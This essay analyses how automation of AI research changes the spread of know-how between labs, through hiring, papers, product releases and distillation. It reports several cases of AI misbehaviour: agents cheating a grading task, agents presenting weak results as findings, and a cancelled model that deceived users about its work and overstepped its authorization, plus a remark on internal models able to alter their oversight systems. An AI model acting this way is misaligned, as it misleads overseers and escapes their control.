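The estimate is probably too low for a rival. Shlegeris asks what would help him make AI safer, and for that purpose he considers the details of model design and training the least important kind of inside knowledge. A competitor would want exactly those details. Shlegeris is also unusually well informed for an outsider, because he talks to company researchers all the time and some occasionally seem to leak important proprietary information to him. A company on another continent, with fewer such contacts, would gain more from hiring an insider.

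One commenter on the post believes that companies have kept many trade secrets from the public, and that much more knowledge flows between the leading laboratories than from them to open-weight developers. If so, a recruit's value depends heavily on who is hiring. She may mostly confirm what another leading laboratory has already heard, but she may be the only source of that knowledge for a company outside the leading group.

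The same 2.5-month lag would matter more if progress sped up. Shlegeris expects employees' information advantage to shrink in the near term, as companies release models faster. He thinks it could then grow much larger if AI speeds up one company's research enough to put it ahead, since that company would be under less pressure to release anything and the gossip might stop.

### What the law allows

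A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based, bans such clauses. According to research cited by Wang and colleagues, the ban increased movement between employers in the state's technology industry and helped Silicon Valley to form.

In the 1970s, average annual staff turnover exceeded 35% at Silicon Valley's electronics firms and reached 59% at small ones, according to a study by AnnaLee Saxenian that Singh and Agrawal quote. The firms' early lawsuits against former employees were slow or inconclusive, and most firms came to accept high turnover as part of doing business there.

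Other American states enforce non-compete clauses to varying degrees. These clauses may have only a modest effect on mobility. One study cited by Wang and colleagues found that executives who had signed a non-compete were about 1.8% less likely to leave in a given year.

British law gives employers more control, which matters for Google DeepMind's staff in London. An employer there can enforce a reasonable non-compete clause, or hold a departing employee to a long notice period on full pay while giving her no work. If inside access gives her 2.5 months of foresight, what she knows about plans and recent results would be out of date after a six-month wait. Her judgement about how to run a large experiment would stay useful for longer, so a waiting period protects know-how less well.

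Where non-compete clauses are void, a company has to show that somebody took or used specific secrets. Apple is trying to show this in a suit against OpenAI, which now employs more than 400 former Apple employees. According to Axios, Apple alleges that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to extract confidential information from prospective hires. All of those hires could have been lawful. But the alleged method would not always appear in job records, because a company can learn something from a candidate who never joins.

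### How few people would have to know

Automation could reduce the number of people who know a method, but a company would need to keep that number very small to prevent a leak. If each of *n* people who know a method independently has a one-in-ten chance of joining a rival in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so that year is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| People who know the method | Chance that at least one joins a rival within a year | Average wait until the first one does |
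|---|---|---|
| 40 | 99% | 3 months |
| 10 | 65% | 11 months |
| 3 | 27% | 38 months |

With 10 people instead of 40, a leak within the year is still more likely than not, but the wait for one grows from 3 months to 11, which is a long time in this industry.

The one-in-ten chance is an assumption, and automation could raise or lower it. A company with fewer researchers can pay each of them more to stay, but rivals can also concentrate their offers on fewer people, each of whom knows more. People also don't always leave independently of one another. The departures from Thinking Machines suggest that one co-founder's exit may make the next more likely.

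There is little sign so far that automation is shrinking research teams. Meta laid off staff in the same year that it made enormous offers to a few researchers, which fits a shift towards fewer and more expensive people, but the reports don't attribute the layoffs to AI doing the work. Career records like those Wang and colleagues used could eventually show such a change, but theirs end in 2023, before AI agents did much research.

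### Whether people who direct agents still learn the methods

The engineer at Anthropic who handed Claude tens of thousands of crashing training jobs could tell a new employer in one sentence that an obscure debugging flag had caused the problem, which would save the employer some trouble. But she did not run the tests that isolated the flag, so she may be no better at finding the next fault. This suggests that people who direct agents keep the results of the work but gain less of the skill that comes from doing it.

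Two pieces of evidence bear on this, though neither involves researchers who direct agents. Wang and colleagues found that recruits who had held broad jobs seemed to bring more to their new employers. Directing agents is also a broad job, so a researcher who does it might bring more to a new employer too. But Wang and colleagues attribute the value of these recruits to repeated experimentation, through which people learn for themselves what works and what breaks. A reader of Shlegeris's post similarly argues that passive access to all of a laboratory's information is worth less than being able to run one's own experiments and learn from them.

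A supervisor probably learns more when she has to check the agents' work closely. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents did all the engineering but presented weak negative results as findings. A supervisor of such agents has to work out which failures are real, which is the knowledge about failed approaches that rivals would most like to have. If agents become reliable enough that nobody needs to check them, supervisors will have less reason to study the details. The know-how would then be mainly in the agents' logs and in the models themselves.

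Logs are also easier to protect by law than memories. Arrow's difficulty was that information in a person's head has no clear boundaries, but a log is a document, and an employer can prove that somebody copied it. Taking the logs would be theft, whereas an employee who remembered the same lessons could often use them legally. As more of the research record moves into files, the law would protect a larger share of what a company knows, even if the number of researchers stayed the same.

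Automation also changes how quickly a new employer can use what a recruit knows. The company used to be limited by how much its engineers had time to try, but agents can now write and run the experiments. With enough compute, it could test a method she remembers soon after she arrives. Agents could also ease the bottleneck that Singh and Agrawal found, where the recruit did almost half of the work of applying her own ideas. She would be most useful to a follower whose agents are good at engineering but poor at choosing what to try, like the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested. However, some of her skill may lie in directing her former employer's unreleased model, which would be less useful at a company without a comparable one.

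The prospect of automation may be making researchers more willing to change employers. Some told Axios they think the time to earn a premium for their expertise is running out, because AI systems may eventually do more of the work of developing new models. Others want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before a possible stock-market listing. Moves between companies could therefore increase for a while before automation reduces them.

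## Conference papers and other published research

Papers spread knowledge more widely than researchers changing jobs do, because every company can read them, including those that could never have hired the researcher. The argument that automation cuts rivals off depends on the assumptions that companies publish partly to please their researchers and will publish less when they employ fewer of them. Whether that is right depends on why companies publish discoveries they paid for.

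### Why companies publish

One reason companies publish research is recruitment. Many scientists value recognition from other scientists, which Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, calls a "taste" for science. A company that lets them publish can therefore attract better people or pay them less. The paper also describes publishing as a possible "ticket of admission" to open research. Taking part lets a firm learn about other people's discoveries earlier and in more detail, which makes its own research more productive.

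Companies also publish to improve their standing with customers and investors, and to get outsiders to build on their work. If a company's method becomes standard, academics test it, students learn it and programmers write tools for it, at no cost to the company. But rivals benefit too. Google published the Transformer, a neural network design, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

Stern tried to measure what the right to publish is worth to scientists. In 1998 and 1999 he surveyed biologists who were looking for permanent jobs, most of them finishing postdocs. He compared the offers each person had received, rather than salaries across people, because the most able candidates tend to get offers that are both better paid and more scientifically attractive. He therefore kept only candidates with at least two research offers, which left 66 people with 166 offers. The salary analysis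 used 123 of those offers.

Across the whole sample, jobs that allowed publication paid about the same as jobs that did not. But when Stern compared offers to the same person, those that allowed publication paid about 25% less. He calculates that a 20% discount on salaries would let a firm employ nearly 15% more scientists of equal ability, if salaries made up two thirds of its research budget. AI companies also spend heavily on compute, so the same discount would increase their number of scientists by less.

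The 25% figure is fragile because more than 90% of the offers allowed publication, leaving perhaps a dozen that did not. When Stern excluded academic jobs, the discount shrank and was only marginally significant. A related result was more robust. Among non-academic offers, the jobs that rewarded publication most strongly paid about 20% less than those that rewarded it least.

Scientists also differ widely in how much they care about publishing. *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that some would give it up without extra pay. Those who saw papers mainly as a way to get jobs wanted less compensation than those who wanted to advance knowledge. More able and better-trained scientists wanted more. A company that bans publication may therefore have the most trouble hiring the strongest candidates.

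Hiring at Google DeepMind is a rough test of whether AI researchers feel the same way. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) reports data from the firm Zeki Data showing that the company hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. DeepMind tightened its publication rules during that time, and Zeki's researchers think this may have made it less attractive.

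However, current and former staff gave Nolan several other reasons, including rivals' cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Of those who left in the latest year, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, which also keep their training methods largely secret. If the freedom to publish had been the main attraction, more of them would presumably have gone elsewhere.

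### What automation does to these motives

A company does not have to offer publication rights to an AI system. As automated researchers replace human ones, the company has fewer people to recruit and less reason to publish in order to attract them.

A company's motive to let researchers publish may shrink more slowly than its staff, because the discount Stern measured is a percentage of pay. Suppose researchers accept 25% less in return for the right to publish. A company with 1,000 researchers who would otherwise earn $1 million each saves $250 million a year. If it cuts its staff to 100 but their pay without that right would be $10 million each, it still saves $250 million. Researchers on such salaries may not accept the same percentage cut, since the biologists Stern studied were choosing between jobs that paid about $60,000.

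Companies also use papers to find new staff. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied this at ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes referees' reports on both accepted and rejected papers. They compared authors whose first submission was accepted with similar authors whose papers were rejected despite similar ratings. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six big technology firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) by 4.5 to 6.7 percentage points two to three years later. The effect was strongest for students and postdoctoral researchers.

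All six firms sponsored ICLR at least five times between 2017 and 2025. Sponsors pay between $5,000 and $100,000 for a booth and other exposure, and they often hold recruiting events. A company that no longer needed many junior researchers would have less reason to sponsor the conference.

The other motives don't depend on how many people a company employs. A company with a fully automated laboratory would still want customers and investors to know that it was ahead. It would gain less from outsiders' follow-up work if its own agents could do the same work sooner. It might also have less need to publish in order to learn from other researchers, because its agents could read everything they publish. But the agents would miss the unpublished results that researchers share at conferences.

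### How far publication had already narrowed

The decline in disclosure that Fist and colleagues describe was already clear in 2023, when OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's architecture or training.

Google DeepMind became more secretive too, as Morris and Heikkilä reported in the Financial Times in April 2025. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told them about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's summary, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan adds that the company imposed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research.

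Under a six-month embargo, a rival that could learn a method only from the paper would still learn it, but six months later. In that time, the length of task that AI models can complete would almost triple if it keeps doubling every four months.

Laboratories may never publish some of their research. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* cites researchers quoted in the Financial Times, who said DeepMind held back papers that showed Google's own models performing poorly and others that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. In Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, a current DeepMind researcher says they cannot imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper for general use now. The number of papers a company publishes is therefore a poor measure of its openness, because DeepMind could publish as many as ever and still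 withhold the one its rivals most needed.

Researchers also publish less when they leave universities for companies. Miserocchi and colleagues linked the publications of about 150,000 computer scientists to their career histories. Before moving, those who joined one of the six firms had published more than those who took tenure-track university posts, particularly in AI. Five years after the move, their output of AI papers had fallen by about 46% relative to the university group's, and their output in other areas of computer science by about 65%.

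Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing from the public record as a result. They caution that this number is too high if researchers were publishing unusually fast to get hired, and too low if their output would have kept growing at a university.

A separate study by Akcigit and colleagues, summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute, found a similar result using American census data on 42,000 AI researchers. Those who moved permanently from universities to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year and filed more than six times as many patents. Patents are public, so they replace some of the information that papers would have disclosed. However, the managers Levin and colleagues surveyed in the 1980s rated patents among the less useful ways to learn a rival's technology.

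The effect on the most valuable papers is less clear. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the big firms became relatively more likely to write AI papers in the top tenth for citations. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, which used a different publication database, found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after such a move. If Miserocchi and colleagues are right, a count of missing papers overstates what rivals have lost, because companies kept publishing much of the work that other people used.

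None of this measures the effect of automation. Miserocchi and colleagues followed each person for five years after the move, and their data end in 2023, so the moves took place in 2018 or earlier. Companies were still fairly open then. The six firms in the study also don't include OpenAI or Anthropic. Researchers who join a leading laboratory today probably keep a larger share of their work out of public view than those in the study did.

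### What companies still publish

Chinese developers have continued to publish methods along with their models. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it let anyone download the weights and explained in a paper how it had trained the model by rewarding it for correct answers. A rival can use a paper like this to build a better model.

But DeepSeek was a follower at the time. OpenAI had already released o1, and the R1 paper mainly helped other companies reach a level that OpenAI had passed. A follower has less to lose by publishing, since the leader probably knows most of what is in the paper. DeepSeek's openness is therefore weak evidence that a company would publish its methods once it was ahead.

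*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic and written by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment in automated research. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel to study whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The team released its code, the datasets and the agents' environment.

The techniques the agents invented would probably not help a rival much. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

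The advice on running a team of agents is more useful. Agents made faster progress when each started with a different research direction. When they chose their own, they soon settled on a few approaches, such as having a model learn from its own answers. Detailed workflows written by people tended to make the results worse. The agents also cheated. In one task, they grouped computer programs by the model that had written them and worked out which group was more often correct, without judging the code. A follower setting up its own automated researchers could use all of these findings, and could run the experiment with a model that Anthropic sells.

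Anthropic was much less open about its main research effort when it cut evidence from METR's assessment. The subject may explain the difference, since Wen and colleagues want to relieve a shortage of people working on AI safety, and publishing their tools lets outsiders help.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the papers into 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. An average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The next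 day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others.

The manuscripts give competitors little help in building a model like the one that wrote them. An advisory panel of mathematicians had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and compute behind such results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI gave general estimates of compute but no figures for individual problems, and did not publish the prompts. OpenAI released abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families.

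A competitor learns that a model can produce such results and roughly what each one costs, though even that is uncertain for now. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat claims about a single agent solving problems in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model.

Rivals could also train their own models on the manuscripts, which carry an open-source licence according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The computer-checked proofs would be the most useful. But 722 papers are very little text by the standards of AI training, and they mostly leave out the failed attempts from which a model could learn how to search for a proof.

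The release does show that a company may publish automated research even though no employee needs the credit. When OpenAI released an earlier batch of results, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, it wrote that it wanted to give scientists tools that accelerate discovery. Impressive theorems also advertise the model. A company can do both without explaining how it trained the system, so automation could increase the number of papers it publishes while its rivals learn no more about its methods.

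### What it takes to use a paper

A paper helps a company only if someone there notices it, works out what it omits, writes the code and tests the method on the company's own models.

AI agents could make that work much cheaper, since much of it is engineering, which Kirgis and colleagues' agents did well. AI systems are also good at finding uses for old papers. The key step in one mathematical result by OpenAI's model Astra combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American. A leader that stops publishing new methods cannot take back its earlier papers, and agents may make those papers more valuable to followers.

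Wen and colleagues' agents cost about $22 an hour, including compute. At that price, a company could have agents spend 40 hours on each of 1,000 papers for $880,000, which is less than some laboratories pay a single researcher. Before agents, the same job would have taken about 20 people a full year.

That price applies to experiments on small models, which Wen and colleagues could train in less than two hours. A method that improves a small model may not improve a large one, as they found when they moved to Anthropic's production system. To learn which of the 1,000 methods still work at full size, a follower has to pay for much larger experiments or hire someone who has already seen the results. The leader can have its own agents read the same papers, and it usually has more compute for testing the methods they find.

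## What a product release reveals, and what changes when models are held back

A lab that is behind cannot tell which methods from old papers still work at full scale until it tests them. When a competitor releases a better model, the lab learns that at least one method works at that scale, even if the competitor never explains which.

That knowledge matters most when a company is deciding whether to pay for research. Suppose a method would cost $100 million to find and would be worth $300 million. If managers give the search a one-in-four chance of success, the expected return is $75 million and they turn the project down. If a rival's launch raises their estimate to nine in ten, the expected return is $270 million and they approve it. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the popular story that many runners broke four minutes for the mile once one had done it.

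### What rivals can learn without copying any output

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the launch shows that a company can make a lot public while revealing little about its methods. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which could describe almost any recent model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) is more useful, reporting that this was the first model for which OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising the training. Competitors now know that this worked well enough for a flagship model, but they would have to work out the procedure themselves.

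Rivals learn more about how good the model is. OpenAI claimed a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that when the model came out, nobody outside OpenAI had reproduced any of the company's figures. But once a rival can buy access, it doesn't have to rely on those figures, because it can try the model on its own hardest problems and see where the model fails.

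Rivals can also learn from prices. At launch, OpenAI charged $10 for a million input tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) and $50 for a million output tokens. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, a fifth less. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the new model beat the old one by 5.2% on the Agents' Last Exam test at less than a third of the cost. The lower price explains only a small part of that saving. If the mix of input and output stayed the same, the new model must have used less than 42% as many tokens (0.33 ÷ 0.8). A competitor can work this out from a price list and a test result, then assign a team to look for ways to do the same work with fewer tokens.

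A model's speed hints at its size, because a model with more weights usually takes longer to produce each token on the same hardware. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from, based on how fast they run. Speed is a less reliable hint when a company sells the same model at several speeds, as OpenAI does with Astra, whose fast mode costs twice as much and runs twice as fast. Companies also usually state the context limit, which is the amount of text a model can consider at once. A follower then knows what limit it has to match, but several designs could achieve it.

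OpenAI also published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's risks and how the company tested for them. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the card to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. It also expanded a section on models that reason about how they will be graded. Another company training a similar model could learn from the card which problems to expect and how to test for them. That could help it avoid some failed tests, though it would still have to find its own training recipe.

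A system card can also show how useful a developer thinks its model is for research. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model OpenAI has rated "high" for AI self-improvement. OpenAI released it to ChatGPT subscribers immediately, with more monitoring and stricter filters. This is evidence against the premise that a company will keep a model to itself once the model is good at research, although OpenAI may have a better one that it has not released.

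### GPT-3, where the proof came with a method

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities, traces how other developers acquired models like GPT-3, which OpenAI made public in May 2020. DeepMind trained a better model, Gopher, within seven months. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3, came 23 months after GPT-3 was made public.

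DeepMind and Google's AI laboratories already had the engineers, data and compute. Cottier concludes that they were held up because they did not realise how useful such models were, or how predictably they improved with size. The main thing they lacked was proof, which OpenAI's papers provided. He estimates that without those papers, it would have taken six months for anyone else to discover either a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it. His 90% range is one to 18 months, so the papers may have saved these companies very little time or more than a year.

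Companies with fewer resources needed much more than proof that a model like GPT-3 could be built. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent $12 million on compute for GPT-3's final training run and $49 million including trial and error. For OPT-175B, Meta later spent about $1.7 million on the final run and about $6 million including trial and error, with a core team of 11 people instead of 25. By then, chips had improved and much more know-how and software had become public. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried and failed to replicate GPT-3. Cottier ranks access to compute as the main obstacle, followed by expertise in machine learning and engineering. A poorer follower had to find a sponsor or wait for the cost to fall, however well it understood OpenAI's results.

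Cottier puts publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first among the things that sped up other developers. The GPT-3 paper attracted little public attention. Wide interest began about seven weeks later, when early users posted examples of the model writing working software. People whom test scores had not persuaded could now see what the model did.

OpenAI released GPT-3 along with a description of how it had built the model, so it is hard to tell how much rivals gained just from seeing that such a model was possible. *Publication decisions for large language models*, another part of Cottier's study, found that researchers at leading companies still had a strong incentive to publish their training process, model design and settings. Today a release still shows rivals what is possible, but they learn far less about how the model was built.

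### AlphaFold 2, where outsiders had an outline

AlphaFold 2 is a closer parallel to present conditions. DeepMind showed what the system could do in late 2020 at CASP14, a competition in predicting the shapes of proteins, but did not publish the full method until 15 July 2021. An academic team that had tried to reproduce AlphaFold 2 published its own system, RoseTTAFold, on the same day, so it had done its work without DeepMind's paper.

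For those seven months, outsiders knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2. It was a single trained system that predicted a protein's structure from the sequences of related proteins, lined up for comparison. It used attention, a technique by which a network learns which parts of its input are relevant to one another, and the part that built the structure handled a protein consistently however it was rotated. DeepMind had not revealed the specific architecture, the loss functions (formulas for the error that training tries to reduce) or its innovations in training.

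From this outline, the academics built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80.3% on the CASP14 proteins, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. The score measures how closely a predicted shape matches the real one. Epoch AI read both values off a chart. RoseTTAFold fell short of a perfect score by about twice as much as AlphaFold 2.

It is hard to say how much of the difference the missing details would have made up, because the academics also had less compute. Epoch AI estimates that training took 1.4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations for RoseTTAFold and about 3 × 10²¹ for AlphaFold 2. Still, a small team that knew the goal was reachable, and roughly how to reach it, got fairly close in seven months.

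### o1, where rivals were nearly ready

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1. Epoch AI estimates that o1 took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train and R1 about 4 × 10²⁴. This tenfold difference reflects the models the two companies started from, and is poor evidence of how much compute either needed to find or copy the method for teaching a model to reason. Epoch AI describes the o1 figure as a speculative guess, which assumes that OpenAI started from its existing model GPT-4o and used comparatively little compute on the reasoning training. The figure is therefore mostly an estimate of what GPT-4o took to train.

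Epoch AI also passes on a claim that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. The writer heard it by word of mouth and says only that it "doesn't sound crazy". Even if the claim is true, the catch-up lag would be longer than two weeks, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. According to Shlegeris, OpenAI had kept the work behind o1 secret for about ten months. Anthropic could therefore have been many months behind OpenAI when it caught up.

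A company that could do this in two weeks must already have had a strong model, enough compute and most of the training software, and it may have had a similar project under way. It would have learned from the announcement which of several things to do next. DeepMind was in much the same position in 2020. Proof that something is possible seems to help followers most when they can almost do it already, and those followers are the rivals a leader has most reason to worry about.

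### Why companies have held models back

While a company withholds a model, its rivals have no proof to act on. OpenAI had caused such delays before it held back GPT-4 for six months. Cottier estimates that OpenAI delayed its GPT-3 paper by four months and that DeepMind delayed its Gopher paper by nine. Both companies seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model, and he thinks the delays probably slowed other developers significantly.

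Publication delays also make it hard to tell how far one company was behind another. DeepMind published the Gopher paper in December 2021, 19 months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, but it had trained Gopher by December 2020. OpenAI must have had GPT-3 at least four months before publishing it. The true lag was therefore at least 11 months, but well short of 19.

Some delays in 2026 were much shorter, such as Anthropic's one-month delay with Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, starting with organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, and promised access to paying ChatGPT customers and developers within days. Only a small group of trusted testers received the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities. Axios reports that this was because Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed in its "critical" category for cybersecurity, meaning that it could potentially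 find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems.

For a rival AI company, this hardly counts as withholding. The rival had to wait a few days for a subscription, and what it still could not use was better suited to breaking into computer systems than to training models.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger case, because customers never received it. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026 and expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026)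 cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet safety standards. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, nearly two months after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI's conduct supports its explanation. Bloomberg reports that the company briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. A company trying to extend its lead would have withheld the model but kept training, because a pause gives rivals time to catch up.

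A model that goes beyond its instructions is also risky to use as an automated researcher. Stix and colleagues point out that a company may let an internal model change the company's code, start experiments on its computers and even alter the systems meant to oversee the model. Customers' versions don't have these permissions. The fault that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market would therefore be at least as worrying in OpenAI's laboratory.

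None of these cases shows a company withholding a model to disadvantage its rivals, although a company can have both safety and commercial reasons for doing so. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic, in its filing for a stock-market listing, says it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. Outsiders cannot easily check such decisions, and a company might find it easier to be cautious about a model that would also help its competitors if released.

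Automation could make release delays longer even if companies' reasons for holding models back don't change. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports the company's warning to investors that, if models help build their successors, new ones could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard. Suppose a company finishes a model every two months and needs four months to test each one. Whenever it releases a model, it already has two newer ones. If its staff can use those during testing, rivals are at the same disadvantage as if the company had withheld the models deliberately.

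### What it costs to wait

Anthropic is an early example of what a company can lose by holding back a model. Stix and colleagues cite an employee who told a journalist that in May 2022 the company had a model "as capable as ChatGPT". OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and it became a household name.

Anthropic's finances show how much money is now at stake. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. Its revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and about $11.6 billion in the second, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports third-quarter revenue of roughly $17 billion, based on an amended filing.

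The company also reported a net loss of $104 billion for those nine months, but much of it came from changes in the accounting value of notes that convert into shares. Its operating loss in the first half of the year was only $693 million, so revenue covered about 96% of its operating costs. Mint reports that compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, over the nine months, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion, more than half of revenue.

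OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, so it has not had to publish comparable accounts. Press estimates of its 2026 revenue are unconfirmed.

Customers seem to notice quickly when a competitor has a better model. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 145% from the first quarter to the second and by less than 50% from the second to the third. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to the quality of its models, since users disliked several versions of Claude Opus while Astra impressed them. He also mentions problems with data retention and claims that usage dips in the summer quarter. If he is right about quality, a company that held back its best model could lose business within months.

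If Anthropic withheld a new model for three months, its customers might move a tenth of their spending elsewhere in that time. At the third-quarter rate of spending, Anthropic would then lose $1.7 billion, about as much as it spent on compute and infrastructure in three and a half weeks. It could easily absorb that loss, since it has $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi.

A much longer absence from the market would strain Anthropic's finances. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, with about half due through 2030. Those payments average more than $100 billion a year, so without sales the company's cash would last little more than a year. According to NDTV Profit, most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure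 costs are fixed.

Investors could make up the difference, but they also look at sales. Cyprus Mail reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some financial details. A leading lab that stopped selling for years would need very patient investors. They might agree if they believed automated research would pay off soon enough. Thezvi interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve itself, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to do so.

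A company that sold only its second-best model might lose little business in some fields. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol alongside GPT-6.2 Astra, and InfoCity reports that Sol scored less than 0.5% below Astra on a programming test for about a fifth of the cost. OpenAI could apparently have served many programming customers with Sol alone and kept Astra to itself. InfoCity also reports that OpenAI's employees use Sol as their standard model, which would mean that much of the company's everyday work runs on a model rivals can buy.

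### What an unreleased model still gives away

AlphaFold 2 had been announced but not released when the academics built RoseTTAFold. Its test results and an outline were enough to get them started. OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts offer rivals similar clues about the unreleased model that wrote them. Even with GPT-6.1 Astra, rivals learned from the press that OpenAI had built a model expected to be much better at working alone, and that it had trouble staying within its instructions, so any company training a similar model now knows what to test for.

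Rivals cannot try a model that has been announced but not released on their own problems, measure its speed or collect its answers to train on. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists how outsiders normally learn about a released system: its arrival on the market, user reports, researchers' analysis, media coverage and competitors' scrutiny. Internal deployment creates none of these signals, so outsiders depend on what the company decides to disclose. An internal system may not have distinct versions for a rival to respond to, because a company without customers to consider can keep changing it.

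Companies nevertheless disclose a good deal about their internal systems. Some do it for scientific credit. Meta used TestGen-LLM only on Instagram and Facebook, yet Stix and colleagues know about it from an academic paper. Others do it to raise money, because a company that wants to sell shares has to explain its plans and risks. Anthropic's filing also shows competitors how much computing capacity it has contracted for. According to Mint, Anthropic states in the filing that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. That figure, along with METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic now works, can give some confidence to followers that doubted whether to invest in automating their own research.

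Rivals already have general proof that AI can speed up AI research, but they may stop receiving proof that particular methods work. When OpenAI released o1, it pointed every competitor towards one large idea. An automated researcher might instead improve a model through hundreds of small changes to its data, training code and settings. Rivals would see that the released model was better and cheaper, but they would have no single idea to look for.

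## Training on a rival's model outputs

Distillation lets a follower benefit from a competitor's research without knowing what the research was. Even if an automated researcher improved a model through hundreds of small changes, the model's answers reflect all of them, and a second model can learn to imitate those answers. But the follower has to obtain the answers, so distillation depends on which models the leader sells access to.

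### How a company distils a model it does not own

The work has five steps:

1. The follower chooses prompts, usually tasks at which the teacher is clearly better than its own model, such as finding faults in a large program.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher, often several times each, and saves the answers.
3. It filters the answers, discarding those that are wrong, garbled or nearly identical to others.
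4. It fine-tunes the student, which means continuing the student's training on the remaining examples so that it becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.
5. It continues with reinforcement learning. The student attempts new tasks by itself, and the training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a good score.

Filtering can make the training data better than the teacher's typical answer. Suppose the teacher solves a hard problem one time in five. A follower that asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one correct solution (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and it can train on only the correct ones. This is easiest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo et al., 2025) describes a program that compares a model's final answer with the known solution. No program can check a research proposal in this way, so a person or another model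 has to judge it, and may judge wrongly.

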